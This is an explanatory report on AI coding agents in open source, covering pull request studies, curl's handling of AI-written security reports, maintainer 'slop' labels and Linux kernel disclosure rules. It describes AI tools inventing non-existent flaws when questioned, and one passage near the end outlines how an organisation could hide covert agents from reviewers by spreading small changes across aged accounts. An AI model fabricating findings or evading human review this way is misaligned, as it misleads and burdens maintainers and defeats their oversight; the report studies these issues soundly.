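Siddiq, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Security in the Age of AI Teammates*, found 1,293 security-related pull requests among more than 33,000 by the five agents in AIDev. Most of these hardened a project with tests, settings or better error handling, and relatively few repaired a known flaw. Maintainers merged them less often than agents' other pull requests and took longer to review them. Rejection was more strongly associated with complex changes and wordy descriptions than with security topics themselves, which suggests that part of the problem is the effort of reading the pull requests.

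Milanese and colleagues compared merged pull requests in Java projects from January 2025 to April 2026. Overall, 60.1% of those with signs of an agent changed test code, against 59.4% of the rest. But among pull requests of the same size in the same project, the odds of changing test code were 1.65 times as high for agents. In a project where 60% of human pull requests changed tests, about 71% of the agents' would. This difference doesn't show in the overall figures because the share of pull requests that come from agents varies between projects.

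Agents added tests more often than people did and changed or deleted existing ones less often, which leaves people with more tests to maintain. In the 95 projects they could build, the researchers detected no difference in how much of the new production code agents' and people's tests exercised. Tests from agents' test-only pull requests covered less, but that result comes from only 11 projects.

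Studies disagree on whether agents' code lasts as long as people's. Pham and Ghaleb found that later changes removed 7.33% of the functions and classes that agents had added, after a median of 3 days, compared with 4.10% of those that people had added, after a median of 34 days. They suggest that agents do more work on tests and documentation, which change quickly. The difference may also come from the AIDev dataset, which includes many agent pull requests from each project but only a sample of the human ones. If the researchers looked for removals only in that data, they would have missed more of the later changes to human code. Milanese and colleagues cite a study by Sawada and others which found that files written by agents needed less frequent maintenance than files written by people.

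Mazloomzadeh and colleagues searched for commits that fixed bugs and traced the faulty lines back to the pull requests that introduced them. Agents' merged pull requests introduced bugs slightly less often than people's throughout the period, but the difference was negligible. The method identifies fixes by words such as "crash" or "broken" in commit messages, so it misses bugs that nobody reported or described. It also covers only changes that had passed review.

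Review comments also differ little between agents' and people's pull requests. In *Reviewing Beyond the Change*, Farrag (2026) examined 92,042 comments on agents' pull requests from December 2024 to September 2026, a longer and more recent period than the other studies cover. In 6.5% of them, reviewers pointed to existing code outside the change, such as a function the agent should have used. Farrag expected agents to need more of these pointers than people, but found no robust difference within the same projects. The automatic method misses many such references, so the true share is probably higher for both groups. He also cites Haider and Zimmermann, who found that reviewers of agents' code commented most often on whether it worked correctly, followed by its structure, documentation and style. That study had no human group for comparison.

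### Why merge rates mislead

Much of the agents' work gets no independent review. According to *Let's Make Every Pull Request Meaningful* (2026), the same account submitted and merged 77.51% of agents' merged pull requests and 57.63% of humans'. The share of agents' pull requests merged by the person who requested the work is probably higher, because someone who assigns a task to Devin and merges the result isn't counted as the submitter.

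*Higher-Scoring Coding Models Did Not Get More Work Done* (2026) reports even more self-merging among the agent users it studied. Of the pull requests that were merged, authors with a public tie to the repository merged 97% of theirs themselves, and authors without one merged 94%. In one-person projects this is inevitable, since the owner requests the change, reviews it if they wish, and merges it.

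*3100 Opinions on Code Review in an AI World* sets out two readings of "independent review", which differ in who counts as the author. Independent review has become more common if the agent is the author and the person who ran it is the reviewer, but it has sharply declined if the agent is a tool and that person is approving their own work. The second reading seems more useful for judging quality, because the person chose the task and has an interest in finishing it.

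Merge rates may also be too high to show whether agents have improved. In *Higher-Scoring Coding Models Did Not Get More Work Done*, the 1,262 developers who switched to a newer model had already merged 94.5% of their pull requests within seven days, and 83.8% of the developers had merged every one. The share of pull requests naming Claude Fable 5, one of Anthropic's 2026 models, fell from 82% to under 1% and later recovered to about 30%, while the same developers' merge rate stayed flat. The model may have made little difference to the work, but the rate could also stay flat because developers discard bad attempts and merge the rest, even if the newer model saves them a great deal of effort.

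Agents differ in how many of their failures become public. Copilot's cloud agent opens a draft early, so an abandoned task leaves an unmerged pull request, while an abandoned Codex task may leave nothing. This probably explains some of Copilot's low merge rate in AIDev.

The figures cover only declared agents, and undeclared ones could do better or worse. Experienced developers who remove the trailer may check the work carefully, but people who expect a maintainer to refuse AI-written code also have a reason to hide it. The human group also includes undeclared agent work, which can shift that group's rate in either direction.

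### Whether results can tell an agent from a person

It is almost impossible to tell from a pull request's outcome whether an agent or a human wrote it. In the matched sample of 1,134 pull requests from Watanabe and colleagues, guessing "agent" for every rejected one and "human" for every merged one would be right 608 times, or 53.6%, compared with 50% for a coin toss. Larger gaps between agents' and humans' merge rates, such as Devin's, occur in samples that also differ in their projects and authors.

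Other measures do little better at distinguishing agents' pull requests from human ones when researchers pool the agents. Mazloomzadeh and colleagues compared 2,275 merged agent pull requests with 2,275 human ones from the same projects and periods, using the number of commits, files, changed lines, comments and contributors, and the time to merge. All the differences were negligible by the usual standard. The largest was in time to merge. The agent's pull request would be merged faster in only about 57% of random pairs of one agent and one human pull request.

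Individual agents are more distinctive than agents as a group, because their differences partly cancel out in the average. Devin's pull requests attract more comments than human ones, and Codex's attract fewer. If one pull request were picked at random from each of these two agents, Devin's would have more comments about nine times in ten, counting ties as half. It may therefore be easier to tell two known agents apart than to tell agents in general from people.

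The clearest difference between agents' pull requests and people's is in the descriptions. In Watanabe and colleagues' sample, the median description was 355 words for Claude Code pull requests and 56 words for those the same people wrote themselves. Claude Code tends to write long descriptions, so the length is not evidence about the code. A developer who wants to hide the agent can cut the description or ask for a shorter one.

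## AI-written security reports: the record of the curl project

A pull request contains code that a maintainer can run, but a security report may contain only a claim that existing code is dangerous, which maintainers then have to check. Volunteers at the curl project have checked AI-written claims of this kind since 2023, and the project's founder, Daniel Stenberg, has published figures and examples. curl is a tool and code library for transferring data over the internet. By Stenberg's estimate it has more than twenty billion installations, in phones, cars, televisions and servers, so its maintainers can't safely ignore a report.

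### The bounty and its first AI-written reports

curl opened its bug bounty in April 2019 on HackerOne, a platform that handles security reports for many organisations. A separate project, the Internet Bug Bounty, paid the rewards. In January 2024, Stenberg's *The I in LLM stands for intelligence* gave the results so far. The team had received 415 reports, of which 64 described genuine vulnerabilities, meaning flaws that an attacker could exploit, and 77 described ordinary bugs or similar. The remaining 66% were neither. Reporters had earned over $70,000.

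Most reports were therefore useless even before AI played much part, but they had taken the team little time because they were easy to spot. Stenberg compared them to the crudest spam. He complained in 2024 because AI had made bad reports look like good ones, so they took longer to dismiss.

Stenberg's first example was still easy to dismiss. In autumn 2023, the day before curl published details of a serious flaw, someone reported that the details had already leaked. The report combined facts from older flaws into a false story. The sender mentioned using Bard, Google's chatbot at the time, and this helped Stenberg close the report quickly.

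He dealt with the other example from morning to afternoon on 28 December 2023. A user reported a buffer overflow in curl's code for WebSocket, a protocol that keeps a two-way connection open between a program and a server. In a buffer overflow, a program writes more data into a block of memory than the block can hold, which may let an attacker take control. The reporter had a decent reputation on HackerOne, wrote in good English and proposed a fix.

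Stenberg sent a standard acknowledgement and opened the code. Nineteen minutes later he had read it three times without finding the overflow, so he asked where and how it would happen. The replies contained more invented details, which led to more questions. He closed the report that afternoon because there was no overflow.

A reader's comment under the post suggests that the claim may have been prompted by strcpy, a C function that copies text without checking whether it fits. Using strcpy is dangerous unless the surrounding code has already checked the length, which the commenter says curl's code did. A language model can easily notice the risky function and miss the check. One input that triggers an overflow is enough to prove it is real, but to refute a false report, a maintainer has to rule out every route to the suspect line.

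Stenberg saw several signs that an AI had written the replies but wasn't certain. He also didn't think such signs justified rejecting a report, because people who write little English may use AI to translate a genuine finding.

### More reports and fewer genuine ones in 2025

According to Stenberg's *Death by a thousand slops* (2025), about 20% of the year's reports by July 2025 were AI slop, and only about 5% had turned out to be genuine vulnerabilities. He also described a growing number of equally poor reports that the team suspected were AI-written but couldn't confirm, so the 20% covers only the reports that the team recognised.

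Each report took three or four of the security team's seven members between half an hour and three hours each, or 1.5 to 12 person-hours in total. Some members had only about three hours a week for curl, and eight such reports had arrived in the previous week.

The bounty was still producing confirmed vulnerabilities at close to its pace before 2024. The total rose from 64 in January 2024 to 81 in July 2025 and 87 in January 2026, or about one a month in both periods. But the team had to read more reports to find each one, about seven when 15% of reports were genuine and twenty when 5% were.

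### Declarations, bans and public shaming

curl tried three ways of discouraging AI slop, and all of them depended on knowing who was using AI or whose reports were slop. In May 2025 the project began asking every reporter on HackerOne whether they had used AI to find the problem or write the report. Simon Willison, a programmer who writes about AI, quotes Stenberg's announcement, which warned that anyone who answered yes could expect follow-up questions to prove their intelligence.

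An honest answer therefore left the reporter worse off than a false one, and the team had no independent way to check either. The person who mentioned Bard in 2023 had volunteered this when there was no penalty for doing so. The slop continued for the rest of the year despite the question. When Stenberg later estimated how many reports involved AI, he relied on their wording and level of detail instead of on what reporters had declared.

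In the same announcement, Stenberg said the project would instantly ban anyone whose report the team judged to be slop. The rule didn't depend on reporters being honest, but HackerOne could ban only an account, and the person behind it could open another the following week. HackerOne also lowers a reporter's reputation when a project closes a report as not applicable, which Stenberg thought worried experienced users but meant little to new ones. The bans didn't show how accurate the team's judgement was, because nobody could check whether a banned reporter had used AI.

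Stenberg also published a list, *AI slop security reports submitted to curl*, and the project threatened to ridicule time-wasters in public. Such a list can deter only people who know their reports are bad and care about the name on the account. Stenberg believed many senders sincerely thought they were helping, and many reporters use pseudonyms. According to his weekly email of 13 December 2025, two of the six new reports that week were still clearly AI slop.

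### The end of payments

Twelve more reports arrived on HackerOne in the following week, and Stenberg confirmed none of them. He wrote in his weekly email of 16 January 2026 that the team had received seven reports within sixteen hours that month, and twenty since the start of the year. Some of the seven described real bugs, but none was a vulnerability.

By then Stenberg had proposed ending the bounty, and payments stopped on 31 January. His *The end of the curl bug-bounty* (2026) puts the final total at 87 confirmed vulnerabilities and over $100,000 in rewards. The share of genuine reports had fallen from somewhat above 15% to below 5%. Besides AI slop, Stenberg blamed worse reports from humans and people who seemed keener to exaggerate a flaw than to help fix it. Ending payments was meant to remove the motive for all such reports, so the team didn't need to know which ones came from an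 AI. Stenberg rejected the popular suggestion of charging a small fee per report, because international payments are a burden to manage and a fee would also deter people with genuine findings.

HackerOne showed curl how it compared with other open-source projects that paid bounties. Over the previous four quarters, the number of reports to curl had risen sharply, while the number to programs such as Ruby, Node and Rails had stayed mostly flat or declined slightly. Stenberg suspected that money was a large part of curl's problem but did not settle on a cause. Money alone can't explain why curl fared worse, because the other programs also paid.

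The project had no similar trouble with AI-written pull requests. Stenberg credits its automatic checks, about 200 of which have to pass before a person spends time on a change, but curl had no equivalent checks for written claims about flaws.

curl also moved its reporting to GitHub's private channel, which the team soon regretted. GitHub offered no way to publish rejected reports or to label slop for later statistics, and it sent the full text of confidential reports by email, according to Stenberg. The project returned to HackerOne on 1 March 2026, still without rewards. Far fewer reports had arrived in the meantime, but he couldn't tell whether this was because the money had gone or because reporters hadn't yet found the new address.

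### Good reports made with AI

AI was helping people find real flaws in curl well before the slop stopped. In one week of September 2025, the team received two bogus reports whose demonstration code didn't use curl, along with several accurate and detailed ones, mostly from the researcher Joshua Rogers (Stenberg's weekly email of 19 September). Rogers used AI tools to search curl's code. Willison saw reports like his as evidence that these tools are more useful to experienced professionals.

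By mid-October the team had worked through 809 possible issues from two AI-based scanners, ZeroPath and Aisle. About 120 of them (15%) were real problems, which the team fixed (Stenberg's weekly email of 17 October). AI tools had found all three vulnerabilities awaiting publication in December. Stenberg knew of more than a hundred good AI-assisted reports by the time he ended the bounty, according to a Swedish news article quoted in *curl Removes Bug Bounties*.

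In April 2026, Stenberg wrote in *High-Quality Chaos* (2026) that slop was no longer a problem. Reports were arriving at about twice the 2025 rate, and 15% to 16% were genuine vulnerabilities. The share describing real bugs had also risen. Stenberg inferred that almost every report now involved AI, based on the wording and on very detailed duplicates that he thought humans could not have written independently.

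Stenberg's posts give rates, not yearly totals. The first monthly figure in the table is the total divided by the length of the period. The second comes from his May 2026 remark that 18 reports had been two months' worth two years earlier.

| Period | Reports received | Share that were vulnerabilities |
|---|---|---|
| April 2019 to December 2023 | about 7 a month | 15% |
| Spring 2024 | about 9 a month | about 15% |
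| January to early July 2025 | about 2 a week | about 5% |
| April to May 2026 | about 1 a day or more | 15–16% |

When someone asked why the quality had suddenly improved, Stenberg credited changes in the tools and said the project had changed nothing. But the project had stopped paying for reports and moved its reporting twice within five weeks. Better tools were probably still the main cause, because other projects noticed the same trend. Maintainers from more than 25 of them, including Firefox, Python and the Linux kernel, reported it in a poll on the social network Mastodon that Stenberg called unscientific. Ruby was among them, although its reports had not increased in HackerOne's comparison a few months earlier.

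### More good reports than the team could handle

The improvement made the team's work harder, because a report of a real vulnerability takes more work than a false report. Someone has to verify the vulnerability, judge how serious it is, write a fix, find which version introduced it and publish an advisory. On one day in May 2026 the team received 18 reports. Later that month, in *The pressure* (2026), Stenberg wrote that he spent almost all his days on security reports and that his wife had voiced concern about his working hours for the first time. The June release fixed 18 vulnerabilities, a record for curl (Stenberg's weekly email of 26 June).

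The maintainers then refused all vulnerability reports throughout July. One still arrived at Stenberg's private address, and he ignored it. Stenberg later said the pause was possibly the project's best decision in a long while, though he acknowledged that it might only have postponed the reports.

Reports kept coming in the autumn, and on 26 October curl changed its procedure again. People now report low- or medium-severity flaws as public issues on GitHub, and only high- or critical-severity ones stay private on HackerOne. More than 90% of earlier reports had fallen below high severity. Stenberg accepted that attackers would learn of minor flaws slightly earlier, in return for outsiders' help in assessing and fixing them. Outsiders can now read most new reports as they arrive, along with the account name and the team's verdict, before the flaw is fixed.

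### Scans with Anthropic's models

In April 2026 Anthropic announced Mythos, a model that it withheld from general release because of its ability to find security flaws. Some open-source projects were to get access through the non-profit Linux Foundation. Stenberg accepted the offer but never received access, so someone who already had it scanned curl for him.

Stenberg's *Mythos finds a curl vulnerability* (2026) describes a scan report that reached the curl team on 6 May and listed five "confirmed" vulnerabilities. After several hours of checking, the team accepted one as a low-severity vulnerability and classed another as an ordinary bug. The other three were false positives because curl's documentation already described the behaviour. The scan also found about twenty bugs, with almost no false positives.

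Stenberg concluded that the excitement about Mythos was mostly marketing, since the project's earlier AI tools had led to more fixes, two to three hundred in all. The comparison is weak evidence about the model, because those fixes had left fewer flaws to find. Stenberg acknowledged this, and also that Mythos might do better on other code.

On 15 September Anthropic's Luna Tong reported a more serious flaw, found with the company's new OSS Scanner, which searches important open-source projects for vulnerabilities. The flaw was a use-after-free, in which a program keeps using memory after releasing it. A malicious server could interrupt an upload so that curl kept a pointer to released memory, then fill that memory with its own data and possibly make curl run the attacker's code.

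The curl team confirmed the flaw within hours and rated its severity high, the first high rating it had given since October 2023. The report included an environment for reproducing the attack. Stenberg judged that a real attack would most likely just crash the program, but the team still shortened its release cycle by two weeks to publish the fix on 14 October.

curl then enrolled in OSS Scanner itself, and on 5 November an automated email listed 45 vulnerabilities. The team confirmed five of them, all of low severity. It judged 36 to be ordinary bugs and three not to be bugs at all. The last had the problem backwards, and following its advice would have created the vulnerability it warned of. So 41 of the 45 findings identified something to fix, but only 11% were vulnerabilities, which was below the average for 2026. curl had recently raised its standard for what counts as a vulnerability,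 so this share isn't strictly comparable with earlier ones.

### Sorting reports by whether the flaw is real

The curl team handled good and bad AI reports the same way, by checking whether the flaw existed. In a summer 2026 guide for reporters, Stenberg wrote that how someone found a problem rarely matters to a security team. He asks for a short introduction written by a human, a script that triggers the flaw, and if possible a patch. If the script actually runs curl, the team can use it to test the claim without knowing anything about the author.

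A rule against AI-written reports would have excluded the report of the year's most serious flaw. When people urged Stenberg to ignore AI reports on principle, he similarly answered that this would leave curl's users exposed to real vulnerabilities. By November he believed that all of the hundreds of reports from the previous few months had involved AI to some extent. If so, an authorship classifier would flag them all, and the team would still have to check each one. Checking every claim is fair to reporters but takes a lot of work, and the July pause shows that the team was close to its limit.

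Much of this depends on the fact that maintainers can usually establish whether a reported security flaw is real, even if they argue about its severity. Testing can't settle the value of many other contributions. For example, a pull request may add a feature that works perfectly but that the maintainers don't want.

Figures from one project also can't show how common AI-written reports are elsewhere, especially since HackerOne's comparison made curl look unusual. They don't measure how well maintainers recognise AI writing either, because nobody has compared the curl team's guesses with reports of known authorship. The claim that every recent report involved AI is plausible, but its error rate is unknown.

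The record contains even less evidence about who operates the AI. Similar reports from different accounts may come from strangers using the same model, and a report that a person pasted from a chatbot can look the same as one that an autonomous agent sent. The curl team knew that the 45 findings in November came from one source because Anthropic sent them together under its own name. If they had arrived from 45 accounts over several weeks, the team would have checked each one on its merits and might never have noticed the connection.

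## What maintainers flag as AI-written, and on what grounds

Maintainers can rarely judge a pull request by running a script, as the curl team often can with a security report. Since 2025 they have increasingly rejected pull requests as "AI slop", their name for low-value contributions generated with AI. Some add the term to the pull request's title or attach a label. These marks are public, so researchers can study which contributions maintainers took to be AI-written, what reasons they gave, and how far to trust their judgement.

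### Pull requests marked as slop in 10,000 projects

Raskin, Devroey and Vanderose (2026), in *An Empirical Study of Maintainer-Identified AI Slop Pull Requests*, searched 10,000 popular and mature GitHub projects for pull requests with "slop", "ai junk" or "ai spam" in the title, or with labels such as "slop", "ai-pr" and "rejected ai". The search covered pull requests up to the end of July 2026 and returned 1,959. One of the researchers read them all and removed 173, for example where a project used "slop" to mean something else. That left 1,786 pull requests by 1,074 authors in 76 projects.

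The earliest match dates from July 2024. The monthly count stayed at five or fewer until September 2025, when it reached 13. It rose to 62 in January 2026 and 342 in May, then stayed above 320 in June and July. Some of this rise probably reflects wider use of the search term. A project that had the same trouble in 2024 might have closed the pull requests without using the term, and the search would have missed them.

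Two projects account for about 42% of the pull requests in the sample. Transformers, Hugging Face's library for running AI models, has 454, and Click, a Python library for building command-line programs, has 291. Half of the 76 projects have four or fewer. The combined figures therefore depend heavily on how those two teams work.

Of the 1,786 pull requests, 97.9% were closed without being merged. This is largely a result of how the researchers chose the sample, since few maintainers would put a slop label on a change they meant to accept. Maintainers closed about 90% of these, bots 5.9% and the submitters 4.1%. The time to closure is more informative than the closure rate. Half of the unmerged pull requests were closed within about six and a half hours, so maintainers probably spent little time on most of them.

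The median flagged pull request had a single commit, touched two files and added 33 lines. A 2014 study by Gousios and others found the same medians for commits and files in 166,884 pull requests from before AI coding tools existed. A reviewer could not have told a typical flagged pull request from an ordinary one of that period by size alone.

Only 13.9% of the authors disclosed AI use at the outset, and another 1.6% did so after a maintainer asked. These figures don't show how often people disclose AI use in general, because the sample leaves out every AI-assisted pull request that maintainers were happy with and may include some that no AI wrote.

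### The stated reasons

Raskin and his coauthors read the discussion under 1,779 of the pull requests (the other seven were no longer on GitHub) and sorted the reasons that maintainers and bots gave for flagging or closing them. A pull request could have several reasons. The table gives the main reasons.

| Reason | Given by maintainers | Given by bots |
|---|---|---|
| No reason | 439 | – |
| Broke the project's AI policy | 141 | – |
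| Changes made no sense to the maintainer | 122 | – |
| Looked AI-generated, with no further reason | 117 | 54 |
| Changes had no value for the project | 92 | – |
| Broke other contribution guidelines | 88 | 79 |
| Author's profile | 82 | 12 |
| Duplicated another open pull request | 76 | – |
| No sufficient sign of testing | 67 | 10 |
| Fix did not solve the problem | 64 | – |
| Build failed | 42 | – |
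| Objection to AI on principle | 9 | – |
| AI signature in a commit, message or code | 7 | – |

Maintainers cited an AI signature only seven times, although about 250 of the authors had disclosed AI use from the start. Even when the record showed that an AI had taken part, maintainers usually gave another reason or none. Most of the other reasons, such as breaking the build, duplicating someone else's fix or misunderstanding the problem, would count equally against a person's work.

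The paper is inconsistent about how many pull requests had no stated reason. The figure is most of them in the text but 439, about a quarter, in the table. The stated reasons add up to 1,321, so at least 458 had none, even if each reason belonged to a different pull request. The number is higher if some pull requests had several reasons, but the published counts don't show that it was a majority. Transformers and Click account for 339 of the 439. Raskin and colleagues suggest that tired maintainers stopped explaining themselves, though a project may also have a rule against replying, or may discuss such cases in private.

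Few of the reasons maintainers give concern the contributor rather than the code. Maintainers who cited a contributor's profile had noticed, for example, a new account that opened several pull requests in a short time. In Transformers, a bot looked for similar signs, such as a new account that had copied an unusual number of projects within 24 hours. These signs could help identify an automated account because they don't depend on how the code looks.

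The bots' other grounds are less clear. A bot in the Refined GitHub project posted that a pull request looked AI-generated without giving its criteria, and sometimes asked a human author to add a screenshot or video to prove they had tested the change. Such proof may not be hard to fake. *AI Slop is DDoSing Open Source* (Afroz, Miller and colleagues, 2026) draws on emails from a mentor who had received AI-generated screenshots of an interface that didn't exist.

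### What maintainers report

Slop appears far more common in survey estimates than in label counts. In a Linux Foundation survey published in October 2026, contributors and maintainers estimated that 25% of incoming pull requests were low-quality and AI-generated, rising to 31% in projects with more than 50 contributors (Carter, 2026, *Navigating Open Source Software Development in the Generative AI Era*). The label search found marked pull requests in fewer than 1% of projects.

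The two results measure different things. Most maintainers who close a bad pull request probably don't label it, so the search misses it. The survey had only 234 respondents, and people who have trouble with AI contributions may have been more willing to answer it. The respondents' figures are also impressions rather than counts.

It isn't clear what the respondents were estimating. Carter describes the pull requests as low-quality and AI-generated, but Help Net Security's *AI slop is piling up highest on the biggest open-source projects* describes them as low-quality *or* AI-generated, which would include poor changes that people wrote by hand.

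The survey is better evidence of how maintainers experience the extra work. In the larger projects, 64% said that AI-assisted contributions had lengthened reviews, because changes looked clean at first but lacked tests or didn't fit the project's design. Burnout was the main worry in these projects, ahead of code quality. This suggests that pull requests closed within hours are less of a burden than plausible changes that take an afternoon to review, which may never be labelled slop.

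Andrew Lamb helps maintain the database query engine Apache DataFusion. In *My plan for reviewing PRs in Open Source Projects* (2026), he writes that many new contributors had sent large changes over the previous year, with long descriptions that contained little about the problem they were meant to solve. Some opened more than ten pull requests in a day. When he commented, he often received what looked like unedited AI output within minutes. Regular contributors sometimes waited weeks for his review.

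Lamb plans to prioritise pull requests from people who use the software, earlier contributors, and accounts more than a year old with a reasonable history elsewhere, as well as those that other contributors have already approved, rather than work out which ones an AI wrote. Past behaviour seems a sensible guide to whether someone will answer questions and finish the job, which is what he needs to know, but it is little evidence of whether they used an agent.

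Another maintainer rejected changes even though they were correct. In *Please stop flooding our projects with AI slop to furnish your CV* (Neil, 2026), he describes three pull requests that fixed spelling and grammar in code comments. They came from an account with almost no activity since 2018, and the commits declared the agent by crediting Claude as co-author. He closed all three without comment because he suspected that the contributor wanted a fuller GitHub profile and had no interest in the project.

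Knowing that AI was involved can also change how a reviewer reads the code. Aaron Powell, a maintainer who works at Microsoft, told Information Age that he would probably be "less hypercritical" of work done purely by a human. If many reviewers react as he does, declaring an agent puts contributors at a disadvantage, as it did people who reported flaws to curl. About one in five contributors in the Linux Foundation survey said they never mention their use of AI.

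### Pull requests and merge rates in 294 projects

Labels and impressions both depend on what maintainers believe. Afroz and her coauthors looked for signs of the same pressure in two measures that don't, the number of pull requests and the share that maintainers merged. They collected about 1.2 million pull requests from 2023 to 2025 across 294 active projects with at least 5,000 stars. They excluded accounts whose names marked them as bots, which probably removed most work from agents' own accounts, such as Devin's.

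They fitted a statistical model to the weekly figures for 2023 and 2024, used it to project the 2025 figures as if nothing had changed, and compared the projection with the actual figures.

| Measure in 2025 | Difference from the projection |
|---|---|
| Pull requests, all contributors | +6.80% |
| Share merged, all contributors | −1.06% |
| Share merged, recurring contributors | −3.45% |
| Pull requests, one-time contributors | +5.84% |
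| Share merged, one-time contributors | −18.18% |

The 6.80% corresponds to about 520 extra pull requests a week across the 294 projects. Merge rates barely changed overall, but for people who contributed to a project only once, the rate fell about nine percentage points below the model's projection of roughly half.

People who contributed only once sent just 25 or so of the 520 extra pull requests a week, although maintainers often blame them for the increase. The rest came from people who had contributed at least twice. Not all of these were trusted regulars, since the group would also include someone who sent ten pull requests in one day. A few busy projects may also account for much of the increase. In Kibana, a tool for displaying data, weekly pull requests rose from 364 in 2024 to 545 in 2025, a rise equal to about a third of the extra 520.

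The study treats every departure in 2025 from the earlier trend as an effect of AI. The data don't identify which pull requests involved AI, and there is no comparison group of projects that AI didn't reach. When the researchers reran the analysis as if the change had come in January 2024, they correctly found no effect on pull requests but found a false effect on issues, so the results for issues are less reliable. The study gives reasonable evidence that something changed in 2025, and AI tools are a likely cause, but other causes could have contributed.

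### How good a detector human judgement is

Nobody knows how often maintainers are right when they call a pull request AI-written. To find out, researchers would need to test them on pull requests of known authorship, which neither Raskin and colleagues nor Afroz and colleagues did.

The slop study reports a precision of 91.17%, meaning that in 91.17% of the matches, the title or label really did call the pull request slop. The figure doesn't measure how many of them an AI wrote. If a maintainer had wrongly labelled a beginner's handwritten code as slop, the check would have counted it as a correct match.

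Recall is also unknown, and it is probably low for good work. Maintainers mostly use the slop label when a pull request is bad or unwanted, so a competent change by an undeclared agent gives them no reason to use it. In 2025 maintainers merged most of the declared pull requests from some agents, and many undeclared ones are presumably just as good. Few projects look for AI systematically. According to Help Net Security, maintainers in the survey mostly trusted contributors they knew or read the code themselves, and about a quarter had no check for AI-assisted work.

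A slop label combines a judgement about quality with a guess about authorship. Maintainers with long queues have little reason to separate the two, because they would reject a useless change whoever wrote it. But the combination makes the labels less reliable as evidence of AI authorship. A classifier trained to separate labelled pull requests from merged ones would mostly learn what maintainers dislike.

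Maintainers also get little feedback on whether their guesses about AI authorship are right. If they close a pull request within hours and the author leaves, they never learn whether an AI wrote it, and they don't find out when good code they merged came from an undeclared agent. Years of reviewing may therefore make them better at judging code but not at telling whether an AI wrote it.

Human reviewers would be an obstacle to an organisation running agents in secret mainly if the agents' work was poor or arrived in obvious bursts. The organisation could spread small, correct changes over many projects, using accounts with some history, so that each maintainer saw only one or two ordinary pull requests. The labelled data contains little sign of such coordination. Most flagged authors appear in it only once, and although one had 52 flagged pull requests, that could be an enthusiastic individual.

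### Who is wrongly flagged

Newcomers are probably the people maintainers most often mistake for AI users. Several of the grounds for flagging are things beginners did long before AI tools existed, such as fixing a typo, ignoring the project's template, duplicating someone else's fix or taking an issue assigned to another person. Beginners also tend to have new accounts and no earlier contributions, which also count against them. People who write little English may use AI only to translate, a case Stenberg raised for security reports.

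Raskin and his coauthors found protests on only 4.1% of the flagged pull requests, and consider this some reassurance that maintainers don't often mistake beginners' work for AI output. The reassurance is weak, because a person whose first contribution is closed within hours, possibly without a reason, has little to argue against and can easily give up. Some of the protests may also have come from people who did use AI, since the count includes authors who only asked for their pull request to be reopened.

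The fall in merge rates for one-time contributors could be because their pull requests have become worse, as many maintainers believe, or because maintainers have become less patient with strangers. Both are probably true to some extent, and the data can't separate them. Lamb's and Neil's accounts show that some maintainers have deliberately become more selective. Lamb admits that his plan creates a chicken-and-egg problem for newcomers who need a track record, but he is confident that motivated people will find a way.

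AI has also made real beginners harder to recognise. A mentor quoted by Afroz and colleagues said that a patch used to show where its author was confused, so the mentor knew what to explain, but AI now hides those gaps. Mistakes had also been a sign that someone was trying to learn. A beginner who uses AI to tidy up an honest attempt may look more like an automated account than one who submits it untidied.

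Some projects may soon apply such judgements automatically. When Afroz and her coauthors surveyed 229 open-source practitioners, 58% said they were likely to flag submissions based on signs such as account age, submission size and sudden bursts of activity. These rules would catch some careless automation, but they would also flag inexperienced people and miss experienced developers who use an agent without saying so.

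## Disclosure rules and limits on outside contributions

Maintainers who can't tell whether an AI wrote a change can ask contributors to say so, or they can restrict who contributes and how much. According to Help Net Security, about a third of projects in the Linux Foundation survey had a formal policy allowing AI-assisted contributions, and one in ten banned them. The rest had no written rule or were still working on one. The survey, though small, doesn't support the claim in Hackaday's *Linux Kernel Drops AI Tag Requirement, Uses Meta AI For Code Reviews* (2026) that most open-source projects have banned or heavily curtailed such contributions.

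Each kind of rule requires the project to find out something different:

| Rule | Example | What the project has to find out |
|---|---|---|
| Say when you used AI | Linux kernel, "Assisted-by" line | whether the contributor used AI |
| Answer for every change | Linux kernel, Mesa | whether the contributor reviewed and understood it |
| No AI-generated contributions | NetBSD, Codeberg | whether an AI wrote it |
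| No pull requests from outsiders | tldraw | which account sent it |
| A cap on open pull requests | Apache DataFusion | how many the account has open |

A code host can automatically enforce limits on outsiders and on open pull requests, using information it already has. The other rules depend on contributors' honesty or maintainers' judgement.

### The Linux kernel's "Assisted-by" line

Contributors to the kernel, the core of the Linux operating system, mostly email their changes, called patches, to public mailing lists. When kernel developers began to discuss a rule on disclosing AI use in 2025, they disagreed about which tools it should cover. According to LWN, a news site about Linux development, Sasha Levin asked whether code completion would count, and another developer suggested requiring disclosure only when an AI had created an algorithm.

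According to It's FOSS's *AI Code Gets Approved in the Linux Kernel… But With Strings Attached* (2026), Levin promised to write down what maintainers had agreed, without committing to enforce it. The resulting document, released with Linux 7.0 in April 2026, asked contributors to add an "Assisted-by" line to the commit message, naming the agent, the model version and any specialised analysis tools. Contributors didn't need to list ordinary tools such as editors and compilers. A second document warned that leaving out the line might make a patch harder to get accepted.

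In July, Christian Brauner proposed replacing the model's name with "LLM" (large language model), because the names advertised proprietary companies and gave reviewers little information. Jonathan Corbet (2026) circulated the change for comment in *coding-assistants: simplify attribution* and mentioned that at least one maintainer was deleting the attribution lines before applying patches. Another developer, Konstantin Ryabitsev, showed that an agent could also record what it was used for, as in "Assisted-by: LLM [design, codegen, tests]". By September, *AI Coding Assistants* in the Linux kernel documentation specified only "LLM", followed by any analysis tools.

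Few Linux kernel patches had the line disclosing AI use. In a mailing-list message of July 2026, Corbet counted 706 tagged commits in the first test version of Linux 7.2, about 5% of the total. Through the seventh test version of the next development cycle, 1,884 of 18,533 commits had the line, or about 10%, according to Linux Stans' *Linux Kernel Quits Making Devs Admit AI Use. Linus Explains* (2026), citing LWN. The share doubled after the kernel simplified the line, but wider use of AI could explain the rise just as well. Both counts also miss any lines that maintainers deleted.

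Nobody knows what share of kernel patches involved AI, so the compliance rate is unknown too. Dave Airlie, who maintains the kernel's graphics code, guessed that about 90% of contributors now use language models, though not necessarily for every patch. If AI helped with only half of the commits in that cycle, about one in five of those AI-assisted commits had the line.

On 8 October, about 30 invited developers met at the annual Maintainers Summit in Prague and agreed to drop the requirement. Levin posted the change the next day, and by 5 November the Linux kernel documentation no longer had a section on attribution. But the kernel's separate document on generated content, which calls for contributors to disclose code-generation tools, was to stay unchanged, according to Linuxiac's *Linus Torvalds Rejects AI Coding Bans as Linux Rethinks Disclosure Rules*. Developers at the summit also suggested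 that contributors mention AI in the cover letter, the email that introduces a series of patches. A cover letter stays in the mailing list's archive but normally isn't part of any commit, so a search of the kernel's Git history would miss the disclosure.

### Responsibility and bans

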